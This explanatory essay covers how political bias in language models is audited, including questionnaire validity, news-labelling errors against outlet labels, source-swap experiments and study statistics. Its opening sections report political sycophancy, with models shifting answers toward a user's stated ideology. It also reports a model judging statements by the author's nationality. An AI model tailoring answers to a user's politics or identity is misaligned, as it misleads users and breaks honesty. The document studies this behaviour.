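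In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models short user biographies before questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. In all eight models with enough usable answers, liberal users received more liberal answers and conservative users more conservative ones, with a gap of 0.6 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Stated ideology affected the answers far more than race, gender, age or education did.

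The same study also signalled politics through the wording of the question, such as "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented migrants", or through an added slanted premise. The asymmetry was then reversed, with wording that favoured the more liberal side moving answers by 0.74 points from the baseline, compared with 0.23 for wording that favoured the other side. Some of this effect may reflect agreement with the added premises, but the result counts against a general rule that models adapt more readily to conservatives.

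A user's stated identity and stated opinions can affect a model's answers very differently. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately by having 13 models comment on invented news items about 450 policy questions. A description of the user's political group shifted every model towards that group's views. But models that responded more to identity tended to respond less to opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5 moved strongly towards the views it associated with the user's group, yet moved away from opinions the user actually expressed. An audit that used only identity cues could therefore rank models in nearly the opposite order from one that used only opinions.

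The form of the conversation also affects the answers. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick's answers counted as sycophantic on 34.2% of topics when the user asked direct questions and on 94.7% when the user argued for a view.

### How to vary the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel recommend a factorial design, in which the auditor puts every question to the model paired with every asker. Any systematic difference between answers to the same question must come from the asker. The auditor reports both the model's default score (the baseline) and how far each asker shifts it, because models with the same baseline can shift by very different amounts. On the researchers' Compass scale, GPT-5 scored −1.07 by default and GPT-4o scored −1.12. With a conservative asker, GPT-5 moved to +0.47, while GPT-4o moved only to −0.50.

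The askers should include both political sides and several people with no stated politics. *Poli-Bias*, for example, compares the answers given to users from two countries in conflict, both with each other and with those given to a neutral user. The judge rates each pair of answers without knowing which user received which. Given the results of Fu and colleagues, the auditor should also reveal the asker's politics in more than one way, at least through a label and through a stated opinion. Also instructing the model to answer as a conservative or a progressive would show how closely the effect of an asker resembles that of an explicit command.

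Audits need to report refusal rates separately for each asker. It would also help to choose questions on which a model's answers can shift in either direction, and to calculate the shift from different runs than the baseline lean, so that the two do not share random error.

The 26-model audit did none of this. Its Compass prompt described a test for academic research, so its scores can be compared with one another only as answers to an academic tester.

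## Whether a questionnaire measures what its axes are called

Suppose a model scores −5 on the social axis of the Political Compass every time it takes the test, however the auditor words the prompt. The score is reliable, but it shows that the model is libertarian only if the axis measures attitudes to authority. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is named after, usually a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as authoritarianism or intelligence.

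Evidence of construct validity can be convergent or discriminant. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, as two arithmetic tests should. It has discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other constructs. An arithmetic test full of wordy problems may rank pupils almost exactly as a reading test does, and then a low score could reflect poor reading rather than poor arithmetic.

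### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to check both at once. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two instruments and put all the correlations in one table. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. In this invented example, parents and teachers rate the same children on how sociable and how diligent they are.

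| | Sociable (parents) | Diligent (parents) | Sociable (teachers) | Diligent (teachers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sociable (parents) | (0.90) | | | |
| Diligent (parents) | 0.30 | (0.88) | | |
| Sociable (teachers) | 0.65 | 0.10 | (0.91) | |
| Diligent (teachers) | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.89) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that they replace each measure's correlation with itself, which would always be 1. The convergent evidence is that parents and teachers agree fairly well about which children are sociable (0.65) and which are diligent (0.60). The discriminant evidence is that both figures are well above all the correlations between different traits. Correlations between different traits are higher when the same person gives both ratings (0.30 and 0.35) than when different people do (0.10 and 0.12),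 perhaps because an adult who likes a child rates that child highly on everything.

If the parents' ratings of sociability had correlated at only 0.05 with the teachers' ratings of sociability but at 0.64 with the teachers' ratings of diligence, one would suspect that at least one group was not really rating sociability.

### Authority and progress in the 26-model audit

Sakhawat and colleagues found much the same pattern in their models. The Compass's social axis should correlate strongly with SapplyValues' authority axis, but the correlation was 0.05. Its correlation with SapplyValues' progressive axis was −0.64, so models that scored as more libertarian on the Compass tended to score as more progressive on SapplyValues. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that in language models the Compass's social axis mostly measures cultural traditionalism, and so conflates social conservatism with authoritarianism.

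The Political Compass may combine attitudes to state power with views on family and culture in its social axis. It asks about the advantages of a one-party state and whether only wrongdoers need to worry about surveillance, but also whether mothers should be homemakers first and whether abstract art is art. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the axis as covering authority, individual freedom and social norms together. Someone who strongly opposes state power but holds traditional views on the family could therefore get the same middling score as someone with the opposite views on both.

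An experiment in *Navigating the digital spectrum* also fits this explanation. When the researchers told models to answer as an authoritarian leftist, about 74% of the economic answers pointed left, but only 48% of the social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction, about what chance would produce. Both figures exclude the smallest model, whose answers had no direction. The researchers do not settle on a cause. The models may have resisted the role, or they may have played it well, since a secular communist who believes in one-party rule would reject many of the Compass's statements about religion and sex and so score as less authoritarian.

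There is another explanation for the correlation of 0.05, which is that the models barely differ on authority. On that axis of SapplyValues, 25 of the 26 models score between −0.43 and 2.13. The exception is Grok 4, at −4.43, which alone accounts for 64% of the variation. Correlations are hard to detect in so narrow a range, just as height would hardly predict success among basketball players who were all within a few centimetres of each other. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.34 to 0.43. Leaving out Grok 4 changes the correlation from 0.04 to −0.19, by a recalculation from the published averages. (The recalculated figures differ slightly from the published ones, perhaps because the paper used a slightly different set of models.)

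But this cannot be the whole explanation. The differences between the other 25 models are small but repeatable. Each model's score is an average of ten runs, and chance accounts for only about 4% of the variation among these averages. That is too little to obscure a strong correlation, though something else might, such as differences in how models interpret particular statements.

The audit's third inventory, 8Values, helps here because it also has separate axes for liberty and progress. The next table gives the correlations between the scales, based on the 26 models' average scores. Every scale is scored so that higher values mean more liberty or more progress.

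| | SapplyValues liberty | SapplyValues progress | 8Values liberty | 8Values progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SapplyValues progress | 0.17 | | | |
| 8Values liberty | 0.08 | 0.90 | | |
| 8Values progress | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.86 | |
| Compass social axis | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The progress axis has good convergent validity, with a correlation of 0.85 between 8Values and SapplyValues, but the liberty axis has almost none (0.08). SapplyValues does not agree with the Compass on liberty either. The Compass and 8Values correlate at 0.82 on that axis, although some shared questions probably raise the figure. If Grok 4 is left out, SapplyValues tends to rate models as more authoritarian when 8Values rates them as more libertarian (−0.39).

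The Compass and 8Values may both mix authority with culture, which only SapplyValues separates. Alternatively, the authority axis of SapplyValues may not work properly on models. A third possibility is that liberty and progress are correlated in the models themselves, in which case even a perfect pair of scales would correlate strongly. The audit has no human comparison, so it cannot show which explanation is right. If people who took all three inventories showed the same pattern, the fault would lie with the tests; otherwise, it would lie in how models answer them. Sakhawat and colleagues accept that the problem may arise only when models take the test.

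The data show that a model's social score on the Compass should not be read as its attitude to state power. They give less support to Sakhawat and colleagues' recommendation to use inventories with more axes. 8Values has separate axes for liberty and progress, but scores on the two correlate at 0.86, so the second adds little information to the first.

The first version of the paper also argues for more axes because models fall into cleaner groups on 8Values than on the Compass. It measures this with a silhouette score, which is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. 8Values scores higher with two groups (0.42 against 0.34), but the appendix shows that the Compass scores higher with any number from three to nine. The highest score overall is the Compass's 0.46 with three groups.

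### Two answers on economics

The economic axes of the Compass and SapplyValues should also agree closely. Their correlation was 0.55 in the first version of the paper, which is mediocre, and 0.91 in the revised version, which would be excellent.

The tests had not improved. The first figure comes from the 26 models. The second, 0.91, comes from the follow-up, in which seven models answered under ten wordings, and treats the results as 70 separate cases. As with repeated runs, this makes a small sample look large. The 95% confidence interval around 0.91 would be 0.86 to 0.94 for 70 independent cases, but it is about 0.5 to 0.99 for seven models. This wider interval overlaps with the interval of 0.2 to 0.8 around the first figure, so the two results may not conflict.

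Grok 4.1 Fast was also an outlier among the seven models, scoring +3.03 on the Compass's economic axis while the other six scored between −2.5 and −6.3. It accounts for 73% of the variation among the seven averages. If the other six models' scores on the two tests were unrelated, the correlation would still be 0.85, provided the second test had the same spread and placed Grok equally far to the right. The 0.91 correlation therefore mainly shows that both tests separate Grok 4.1 Fast from the other models. The original figure also depends partly on a Grok model, since leaving out Grok 4 lowers it from 0.53 to 0.37 in the recalculation.

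The revised version also contains a plain error. It gives the correlation between the Compass's social axis and SapplyValues progress as 0.72 and lists −0.64 as the "raw" value before the axes were aligned. Reversing an axis changes a correlation's sign but not its size, so −0.64 could only become 0.64. The two numbers probably come from different data, one from the 26 models and the other from the seven.

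A summary table in the same version gives an average correlation of 0.82 between different instruments measuring the same trait and 0.18 between different instruments measuring different traits. According to the table, every same-trait correlation is statistically significant. However, the correlation between the Compass's social axis and SapplyValues authority is 0.03 in this version, which would not be significant with seven, 26 or 70 cases, so the same-trait group cannot include that pair. The analysis was meant to find out whether the two scales measure the same trait, and convergent validity will always look good if pairs that fail to correlate are reclassified as measuring different traits.

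### How the Political Compass produces its score

*Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructs the Compass's scoring with a formula fitted to 322 random sets of answers, which lets us examine the scoring directly. On 50 other sets, the formula's typical error was about 0.003 points on a 20-point scale, so it is practically as good as the original.

Of the 62 propositions, 18 affect only the economic axis and 43 affect only the social axis. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives the same split, while an earlier reconstruction by Gurgurov and colleagues counted 17 and 45. Because the economic axis has fewer propositions, each one counts for more. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points on an economic proposition and 0.47 on a social one. Grok 4's average economic score is −0.44, so reversing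 one extreme economic answer could move it from the left half of the Compass to the right.

This also makes the economic score noisier than the social score. If a model answered at random, its economic score would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points and its social score one of about 1.2.

The proposition that a genuine free market requires restrictions on monopolies by "predator multinationals" has no effect on either axis. The researchers checked it by hand on the website and got the same coordinates whichever answer they chose. Every other proposition counts, including the one about astrology. A model's answer about astrology therefore changes its political position, presumably on the social axis, where each proposition is worth at least 0.36 points.

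The social propositions are also unbalanced, so a model can score as libertarian just because it tends to disagree. This is a problem of validity as well as reliability, because such a model would get the same misleading score every time.

The Political Compass test dates from 2001, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that neither its propositions nor their weights appear to have changed much since. Some of its topics no longer divide people, and it omits newer disputes. The centre of the Compass also does not correspond to the average opinion of any particular public.

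### A comparison with the World Values Survey

Faulborn and colleagues object that the Compass is not a scientific instrument, because its makers have published little about how they developed the propositions or tested them on people. It also contains loaded statements, which push respondents towards an answer. Instead, they use statements from the World Values Survey, which researchers have used for decades to compare attitudes across countries.

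Faulborn and colleagues use a definition from political science, in which an ideology is a set of stable, interdependent political ideas. On this view, a model is politically biased if its answers consistently favour one side, which they measure separately for economic and cultural issues. Two of the researchers classified each statement as left or right and as economic or cultural, with substantial but imperfect agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.77 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

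The researchers combined the 62 Compass propositions with 27 from the survey. They used GPT-4 to write two more versions of each statement, one reworded and one reversed to express the opposite political view. Combining the three versions with ten openings, one of them blank, gave 30 variations of each statement. Eleven models answered each variation three times, for a total of 88,110 answers. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Falcon, Llama and Mistral, all of which developers have since replaced. The researchers used a trained classifier to determine whether each free-text answer agreed with the statement, and dropped the third of the answers with the lowest confidence scores.

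No model was clearly on the right by either set of statements, but the Compass exaggerated some leanings. GPT-3.5 looked more biased overall on the Compass than on the survey, and Llama 2 13B and both Mistral models looked more biased on cultural issues. GPT-4 and the larger Falcon assistant scored about the same on both. Faulborn and colleagues scored both sets with their own formula instead of the Compass's weights, so the difference comes from the statements, not the scoring.

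The two sets also ranked the models somewhat differently. Faulborn and colleagues report a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.71 for economic issues and 0.6 for cultural ones. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so the two sets put about 47 pairs in the same order on economics and 44 on culture. The Compass was better for comparing models than its reputation suggests, but it was a poor guide to the size of the bias.

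To illustrate the effect of framing, they cite two of GPT-3.5's answers. It agreed with a Compass proposition that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, and with a survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. The first counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing. The example is weaker than it looks because a person could hold both views, and a model that tends to agree with any statement it is given would produce both answers. The Compass proposition also drew the more right-wing answer, although overall the Compass made GPT-3.5 look further left.

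Saying that the Compass "exaggerates" treats the survey as the correct measure. The survey's better documentation is a good reason to trust it more, but that documentation concerns people, and the study does not validate the survey's statements for models. Faulborn and colleagues may also have kept part of the problem they set out to solve. One survey statement approves of a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. Their method has to assign it to the left or the right, presumably the right, although left-wing dictatorships have also had such leaders. A model's attitude to authority then counts towards its cultural left-right score.

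### Whether a model has the trait at all

All of this assumes that a model has underlying attitudes that a better questionnaire could measure. When psychologists give a person 40 questions about authority, they assume that one underlying attitude influences many of the answers. A language model might answer each question from patterns in its training text on that topic, with no common cause behind the answers.

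Faulborn and colleagues take the sceptical side, describing models as statistical machines with no intentions or coherent worldview behind their answers. That description fits poorly with their own definition of ideology as connected ideas, but their measure requires only that a model's output be consistent.

Sceptics can also point to models whose answers are too consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested models standing in for human survey respondents and compared them with a human sample. It used a ratio that approaches 1 when two supposedly different traits cannot be told apart. Mistral Large 3's answers failed to distinguish the traits in 11 of 12 comparisons. The correlation of 0.86 between liberty and progress on 8Values may be another example. If a model has learned a stereotype of the progressive respondent, it could answer every question to match, without the mixed views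 that real people have.

On the other side, models' answers have more structure than separate patterns of text would easily explain. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that the share of economic answers pointing left rose steadily with model size in both the Gemma and Qwen families. An underlying disposition should make answers on different topics point in the same direction.

*MindShift* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the MMPI, a long personality inventory that clinicians use, is valid for language models. When models took it, the scales were about as internally consistent as they are in people, except in models whose answers were too inconsistent to trust. When prompts pushed large models towards or away from a trait, their scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. But a model that plays a described character well would show the same shifts whether or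 not it has a personality of its own. A model answering from a stereotype would also give consistent answers, so neither result establishes that the test measures a model's own personality.

Part of the disagreement is about what "trait" means. If it means a conviction, or a single cause inside the model, questionnaires alone cannot establish that a model has one. If it means a regularity in what the model writes, many models clearly have one, but it holds only under the conditions in which it has been observed. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly claims to show only "PCT-based ideological positioning", where PCT stands for the Political Compass Test. Törnberg and Schimmel propose replacing the single position with a "response profile" that records how the answers change with the person asking. A regularity in what a model writes is worth measuring if it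 extends beyond questionnaires, for example to how the model judges the news.

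## What a news-labelling task measures

In the behavioural half of the 26-model audit, each model rated the slant of up to 1,062 of the 1,063 news articles from −3 to +3. The seven whole numbers on this scale stand for far left, left, lean left, center, lean right, right and far right. Sakhawat and colleagues compared each rating with a reference label from Ground News.

Ground News labels whole outlets, not individual articles, by averaging the ratings of up to three organisations. These organisations use different methods, including expert review, blind surveys and structured scoring by analysts, and often disagree. Ad Fontes Media, for instance, places some left-leaning publications closer to the center than AllSides does. If only one of the three has rated an outlet, that rating becomes the label.

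The audit summarises the differences between ratings and labels in two ways:

Mean directional error = sum of (rating − label) ÷ number of ratings

Mean absolute error = sum of |rating − label| ÷ number of ratings

Suppose three articles have the labels 0, +2 and −1, and a model rates them −1, +1 and +1. The errors are −1, −1 and +2. They cancel out, so the mean directional error is zero, but the mean absolute error is about 1.33. LongCat Flash's errors also nearly cancel out, with a mean of −0.05, but they vary more than any other model's (standard deviation 1.66). GPT-5's mean error is further left (−0.33), but its errors vary much less (standard deviation 1.02).

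### Judging text and writing it

Labelling tests how a model judges text that other people wrote. This is useful because software that sorts or flags news by slant does the same job. But a model could label every article correctly and still write one-sided answers, so open-ended writing needs separate tests.

Labelling errors also do not show which side a model favours. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* infers that a model is closer to the side whose articles it labels more accurately, which for the 26 models is the left. But the hostile media effect in people suggests the opposite, since a person who rates articles as further left than they are is more likely to be on the right. The audit gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

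### The published results

The mean directional error is −0.26, so on average the models placed articles about a quarter of a step further left than Ground News did. Of the 26 models, 24 erred to the left. Phi-3.5 Mini erred by far the most (−1.06), but the average without it is still −0.23.

In the first version of the paper, Sakhawat and colleagues describe this result as a tendency to label neutral articles as left-leaning. However, the mean of the models' individual averages, weighted by each model's number of ratings, is −0.257, so the figure covers all the articles, not only neutral ones. For articles labelled "Center", the published table gives the average size of the errors (0.69) but not their direction.

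The choice of articles also accounts for some of the shift. The articles' average label is +0.085, slightly right of center, while the models' average rating is about −0.17. A program that always answered "Center" would therefore have a directional error of −0.085, a third of the models' error.

The audit's most striking result is that the models correctly labelled 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.1% of far-right ones, which Sakhawat and colleagues call a blind spot. The next table adds two columns to the published figures: the number of correct answers, calculated by multiplying the number of ratings by the accuracy, and the error of a program that always answers "Center".

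| Reference label | Ratings | Accuracy | Correct answers | Mean absolute error | Error of "Center" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far left | 78 | 19.2% | 15 | 1.305 | 3 |
| Left | 1,425 | 42.4% | 604 | 1.005 | 2 |
| Lean left | 8,084 | 31.4% | 2,538 | 0.879 | 1 |
| Center | 9,182 | 47.6% | 4,371 | 0.690 | 0 |
| Lean right | 4,546 | 19.9% | 905 | 1.111 | 1 |
| Right | 3,389 | 25.5% | 864 | 1.605 | 2 |
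| Far right | 728 | 2.1% | 15 | 1.880 | 3 |
| All | 27,432 | 33.9% | 9,312 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

### Three articles and twenty-eight

The 26 models each rated 3 far-left and 28 far-right articles, giving 78 and 728 ratings. About 15 ratings in each group were correct, so accuracy was 19.2% for far-left articles and 2.1% for far-right ones. The comparison therefore depends on only three far-left articles. All 15 correct far-left ratings could have come from one article, in which case accuracy on the other two would be zero. Adding models would not help, because they would rate the same three articles. The far-right figure is more reliable, but the 28 articles could still come from just a few outlets.

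Articles at the ends of the scale are also harder to label correctly. Errors on a far-right article can go in only one direction, towards the center. If the researchers rounded decimal ratings to the nearest whole number, "Far right" would cover only ratings from 2.5 to 3, half the range of "Right", which would cover 1.5 to 2.5. A model that sensibly avoids extreme ratings would then score close to zero on both extremes.

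Errors at the ends of the scale can go only one way, so the table also gives the average ratings there. Far-right articles averaged 3 − 1.88 = +1.12, and far-left articles averaged −3 + 1.305 = −1.70. On average, the models rated these articles as slanted in the same direction as their outlets' labels, but milder. This pulls the overall directional error to the left because there are many more far-right articles than far-left ones. The two groups contribute about −0.05 of the −0.26.

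The difference between left and right persists in the larger groups. The models correctly classified 32.9% of all articles with a left-wing label, with a mean absolute error of 0.90, compared with 20.6% and 1.37 for those with a right-wing label. These groups contain hundreds of articles, so they are much better evidence of an asymmetry than the two extremes.

### Always answering "Center"

Together, the 26 models labelled the articles correctly in 9,312 of 27,432 ratings (33.9%). A program that always answered "Center" without reading the articles would have been right on the 9,182 ratings of articles with that label (33.5%), only 130 fewer than the models.

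By mean absolute error, they did worse than the baseline. Multiplying each group's error by its number of ratings gives:

78 × 1.305 + 1,425 × 1.005 + 8,084 × 0.879 + 9,182 × 0.690 + 4,546 × 1.111 + 3,389 × 1.605 + 728 × 1.880 ≈ 26,834

Dividing by 27,432 gives 0.98. For the constant answer, the sum is:

78 × 3 + 1,425 × 2 + 8,084 × 1 + 9,182 × 0 + 4,546 × 1 + 3,389 × 2 + 728 × 3 = 24,676

Dividing by 27,432 gives 0.90.

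The models' ratings still contain some information. They beat the constant answer of "Center" on every group except "Center" and "Lean right", and they lose overall mainly because a third of the ratings concern "Center" articles, on which the constant answer is always right. The models also differ widely, which the pooled figure does not show. Squaring the errors before averaging them penalises large misses more heavily, and by that measure nine of the 26 models beat the constant answer. GPT-5 does best, with an average squared error of 1.14 compared with 1.43 for the constant answer. These figures come from the published averages and standard deviations. Still, if an auditor reports accuracy without a baseline, it is hard to see how little the typical model adds.

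### When the label belongs to the outlet

The models' poor scores could also result from the labels, which describe outlets rather than individual articles. If an outlet labelled "Right" publishes a plain report about a storm, 0 is a sensible rating, but the audit records it as an error of −2. The printed prompt does not name the outlet, so the model has to infer the publisher's reputation from a headline and one paragraph.

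Outlet labels could create the asymmetry between left and right. If the right-leaning outlets in the sample published more plain reports, or expressed their slant mainly through their choice of stories, models would make larger errors on their articles even if the models were unbiased. The audit cannot distinguish this from real insensitivity to right-wing slant.

There is some evidence that outlet labels are better than this suggests. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 97% of article labels matched the publisher's in a public dataset of 34,737 articles. But that dataset has only three categories (left, center and right), so labels match more easily than on a seven-point scale. Its articles also come from AllSides, which picks stories to represent each side's view and is unlikely to include a storm report, for example. The figure may therefore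 be a poor guide to a broader sample of news.

A model's ratings can also follow an article's topic more than its argument. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which describes a tool for analysing news coverage with language models, found that the model associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, regardless of what the article argued. An audit's directional error could therefore change with the topics in the news.

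Errors against article labels vary by topic. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, which tested four models against such labels, measures the difference between rightward and leftward errors on a scale from −1 to +1, with positive scores meaning more rightward errors. Scores on elections ranged from +0.15 for Gemini to +0.48 for GPT, and scores on race were between −0.49 and −0.61 for every model except GPT. The leftward results need some caution because the paper counts a right-wing article labelled "center" as a leftward error but does not count a left-wing article labelled "center" as a rightward one. This definition cannot explain the rightward results on elections, because it shifts scores leftward.

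### A comparison standard

Sakhawat and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism by treating the labels as a standard for comparison, not as the truth. The score of −0.26 then means only that the models and Ground News disagree, and one could equally say that Ground News places outlets too far right.

This reply works well for comparisons between models. A model's directional error is its average rating minus the average label, and the labels are the same for every model. They therefore cancel out when one model's error is subtracted from another's. Claude 4 Sonnet's error is −0.45 and GPT-4o's is −0.07, so Claude rated the articles about 0.38 points further left, and this would be true even if every label were wrong. (A few missing ratings make the cancellation slightly inexact.)

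Comparisons between news sources may also be fairly robust. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), five models labelled the same 10,000 episodes of television news. Their scores differed mainly in spread, and they seldom ordered the stations differently. All five rated Fox News as more conservative than MSNBC was liberal. This agreement suggests that rankings depend less on the choice of model than exact scores do, although the models could all be wrong if they share a bias.

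The reply is less helpful for accuracy and absolute error, which depend directly on the labels. It also cannot support the claim of a blind spot for far-right content, because a model can fail to match an outlet's reputation without missing anything in the article. Sakhawat and colleagues argue that any other standard that defines the mainstream similarly would show similar directional shifts. They did not test this, and the rightward errors on elections in the four-model study are a reason to doubt it.

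### Labels for each article

The most direct improvement is to label articles one by one. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compares models with AllSides labels for 9,830 individual articles. In-house experts set these labels through several rounds of review. A consensus label can hide how much the experts disagreed at first, so an auditor should also report how often they independently gave the same label. If two experts agree on only 70% of articles, a model that matches the final label 70% of the time may be doing about as well as a person.

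The experts should also record their labels before seeing any model's answer. Wang and colleagues had 124 people classify news articles before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. People became more confident whether or not the model's label matched the publisher's. Those who saw a detailed explanation had about three times the odds of changing their answer as those who saw a brief one. Reference labels made with a model's help could therefore drift towards the labels of the model that the auditor wants to test.

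### Swapping the source

Another design keeps the text the same and changes only the name attached to it. Any systematic difference in the model's judgement must then come from the name, so the auditor needs no reference label. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 12 models. The models had to choose the article with the higher journalistic standards, so the experiment tests how they select articles, not how they rate slant.

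In one test, the models chose between generated articles with equivalent content, attributed to different outlets. The researchers used 60 outlets, 20 for each political leaning, and balanced the order of the articles. If the names did not matter, a model would choose each outlet's article in about half of its comparisons. Instead, the standard deviation of these rates across outlets was 21 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and 18 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but only 4 for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further.

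Khan and colleagues then tested the models on real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, with one article from the left, one from the center and one from the right for each event. Most of the larger models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models chose right-leaning articles more often under a left-leaning or centrist name. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about sources did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

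A model's preference for some publishers may not be political bias, because the models had to judge journalistic standards, and an outlet's record for accuracy is a reasonable clue when two articles are otherwise equal. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable, but their experiment shows that a model can appear to be responding to an article's political content when it is partly responding to the publisher.

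Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, varied the author instead of the outlet. Four models rated their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten conditions, such as no named author, "a person", or "a person from China", giving 192,000 ratings. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's average agreement by 6.2 points out of 100, and by 24.4 points on international politics. Grok 2's agreement on international politics fell by 14.2 points.

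In one example, DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" but 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should follow the official position that Taiwan is part of China. The model had apparently started to judge whether the opinion suited its author rather than whether the argument was sound.

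An auditor could use the same method for news labels by having a model rate one text under a left-leaning outlet's name, under a right-leaning outlet's name and with no outlet named. The difference between the first two ratings shows the effect of changing the outlet's name, and the third shows how the model rates the text alone.

### Matched articles

Swapping names cannot show whether a model is equally sensitive to left-wing and right-wing content. To test that, an auditor needs matched articles, such as two reports on the same event that are equally slanted in opposite directions. An even-handed model would give them opposite ratings, for example −2 and +2. If it gave them −2 and +1, the average would be −0.5, which measures the shift without any outlet labels. Making sure that the articles are equally slanted is hard and again requires human judges, preferably from both political sides.

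Even without perfect matches, comparing articles about the same event removes much of the influence of topic. *Media Bias Detector* recommends relying on these relative differences more than on individual labels. An audit should also include similar numbers of left-wing and right-wing articles at each strength of political leaning, so that a model's tendency to avoid extreme ratings is not mistaken for a political shift.

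### Summaries of the news

A summarising task tests what a model writes. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* includes a summarising experiment based on 1,018 political events that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets had all covered. For each event, four models (Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini) each received the centrist article and wrote a neutral summary. The researchers measured whether each summary was more similar to the left-leaning or the right-leaning article.

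To do this, they used another model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Subtracting a summary's similarity to the left-leaning article from its similarity to the right-leaning one gives a score that is positive when the summary is closer to the right-leaning article.

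For most events, the two similarities were nearly equal. Gemini's summaries were slightly closer to the right than the other models'. The largest gap, between Gemini and GPT, was 0.005, or 0.14 standard deviations. With 1,018 events, even a gap this small is statistically significant, but a reader would be unlikely to notice it. The paper contradicts itself about the best summaries, meaning those most similar to both articles, describing them first as closer to the right-leaning coverage and then as closer to the left-leaning coverage. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about a newer kind of tool.

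Similarity is a rough measure of slant. Two texts about the same event share most of their names and facts, so a summary that left out one damaging detail could score almost the same as one that included it. The experiment also needs a baseline, because the centrist article may be closer to one side. Suppose the article scores 0.80 for similarity to the left-leaning coverage and 0.78 for similarity to the right-leaning coverage, and the summary scores 0.79 and 0.78. The summary is still closer to the left, but the model has moved the text slightly to the right. Subtracting the article's scores from the summary's would separate the model's effect from the slant already in the article.

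## Whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour

Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether a model's questionnaire scores predict its errors in labelling news. They found no significant relationship, a result they call decoupling. If they are right, a model's answers about politics don't indicate how it will judge the news, and a developer could change either the answers or the judgements without changing the other.

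### The decoupling argument

According to the argument for this claim, a model's questionnaire scores reflect something stable about it, because they barely change between runs, and its labelling errors reflect how it judges political content. If one disposition shaped both, models with more left-wing scores should make different errors from the rest. They don't, so the scores and the errors must come from separate layers of the model's behaviour.

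The first version of Sakhawat and colleagues' paper suggests that questionnaire answers and behaviour are "governed by largely independent components of the training pipeline". An appendix to the revised version makes only the weaker claim that a political persona in conversation does not necessarily carry over into analytical tasks. The weaker claim is hard to dispute, but the stronger one requires evidence that a link is absent or very small, and failing to find a link is not enough to show that.

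Both statements also assume that the two measurements are valid. Questionnaire scores shift with the prompt, and the news labels describe outlets rather than individual articles. If either measurement doesn't capture what it is meant to, the two could be unrelated even in a model whose political disposition is the same in everything it writes.

### The three regressions

The first version of the paper reported one result, a correlation of 0.065 between a model's economic score and its labelling error on economic news. The revised version reports three regressions, each with one observation per model. A regression fits the line that best predicts an outcome from one or more other variables.

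| Outcome | Questionnaire scores used as predictors | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute error on far-right articles minus absolute error on far-left articles | SapplyValues progress | 0.066 |
| Directional error on "Center" articles | 8Values equality and 8Values progress | 0.244 and 0.790 |
| Absolute error on all right-leaning articles | Compass economic axis | 0.855 |

No p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but one, 0.066, is close. With 26 models, a p-value of 0.066 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, ignoring the sign, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.66. This correlation is just inside the "medium" range on the paper's scale of effect sizes, so the result is poor evidence of independence.

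It is also poor evidence of a link, because the outcome depends on the three far-left articles in the sample. If a model rates one of them one step differently, its average far-left error changes by a third of a step, and the average error in that group is only 1.3. The relationship could come from a single article that progressive models happen to rate differently.

Two of the regressions use absolute error, which ignores direction. Only the regression on "Center" articles tests for a political direction. Its negative values mean that the models rate centrist articles as more left-leaning, but the appendix wrongly describes them as meaning more right-leaning.

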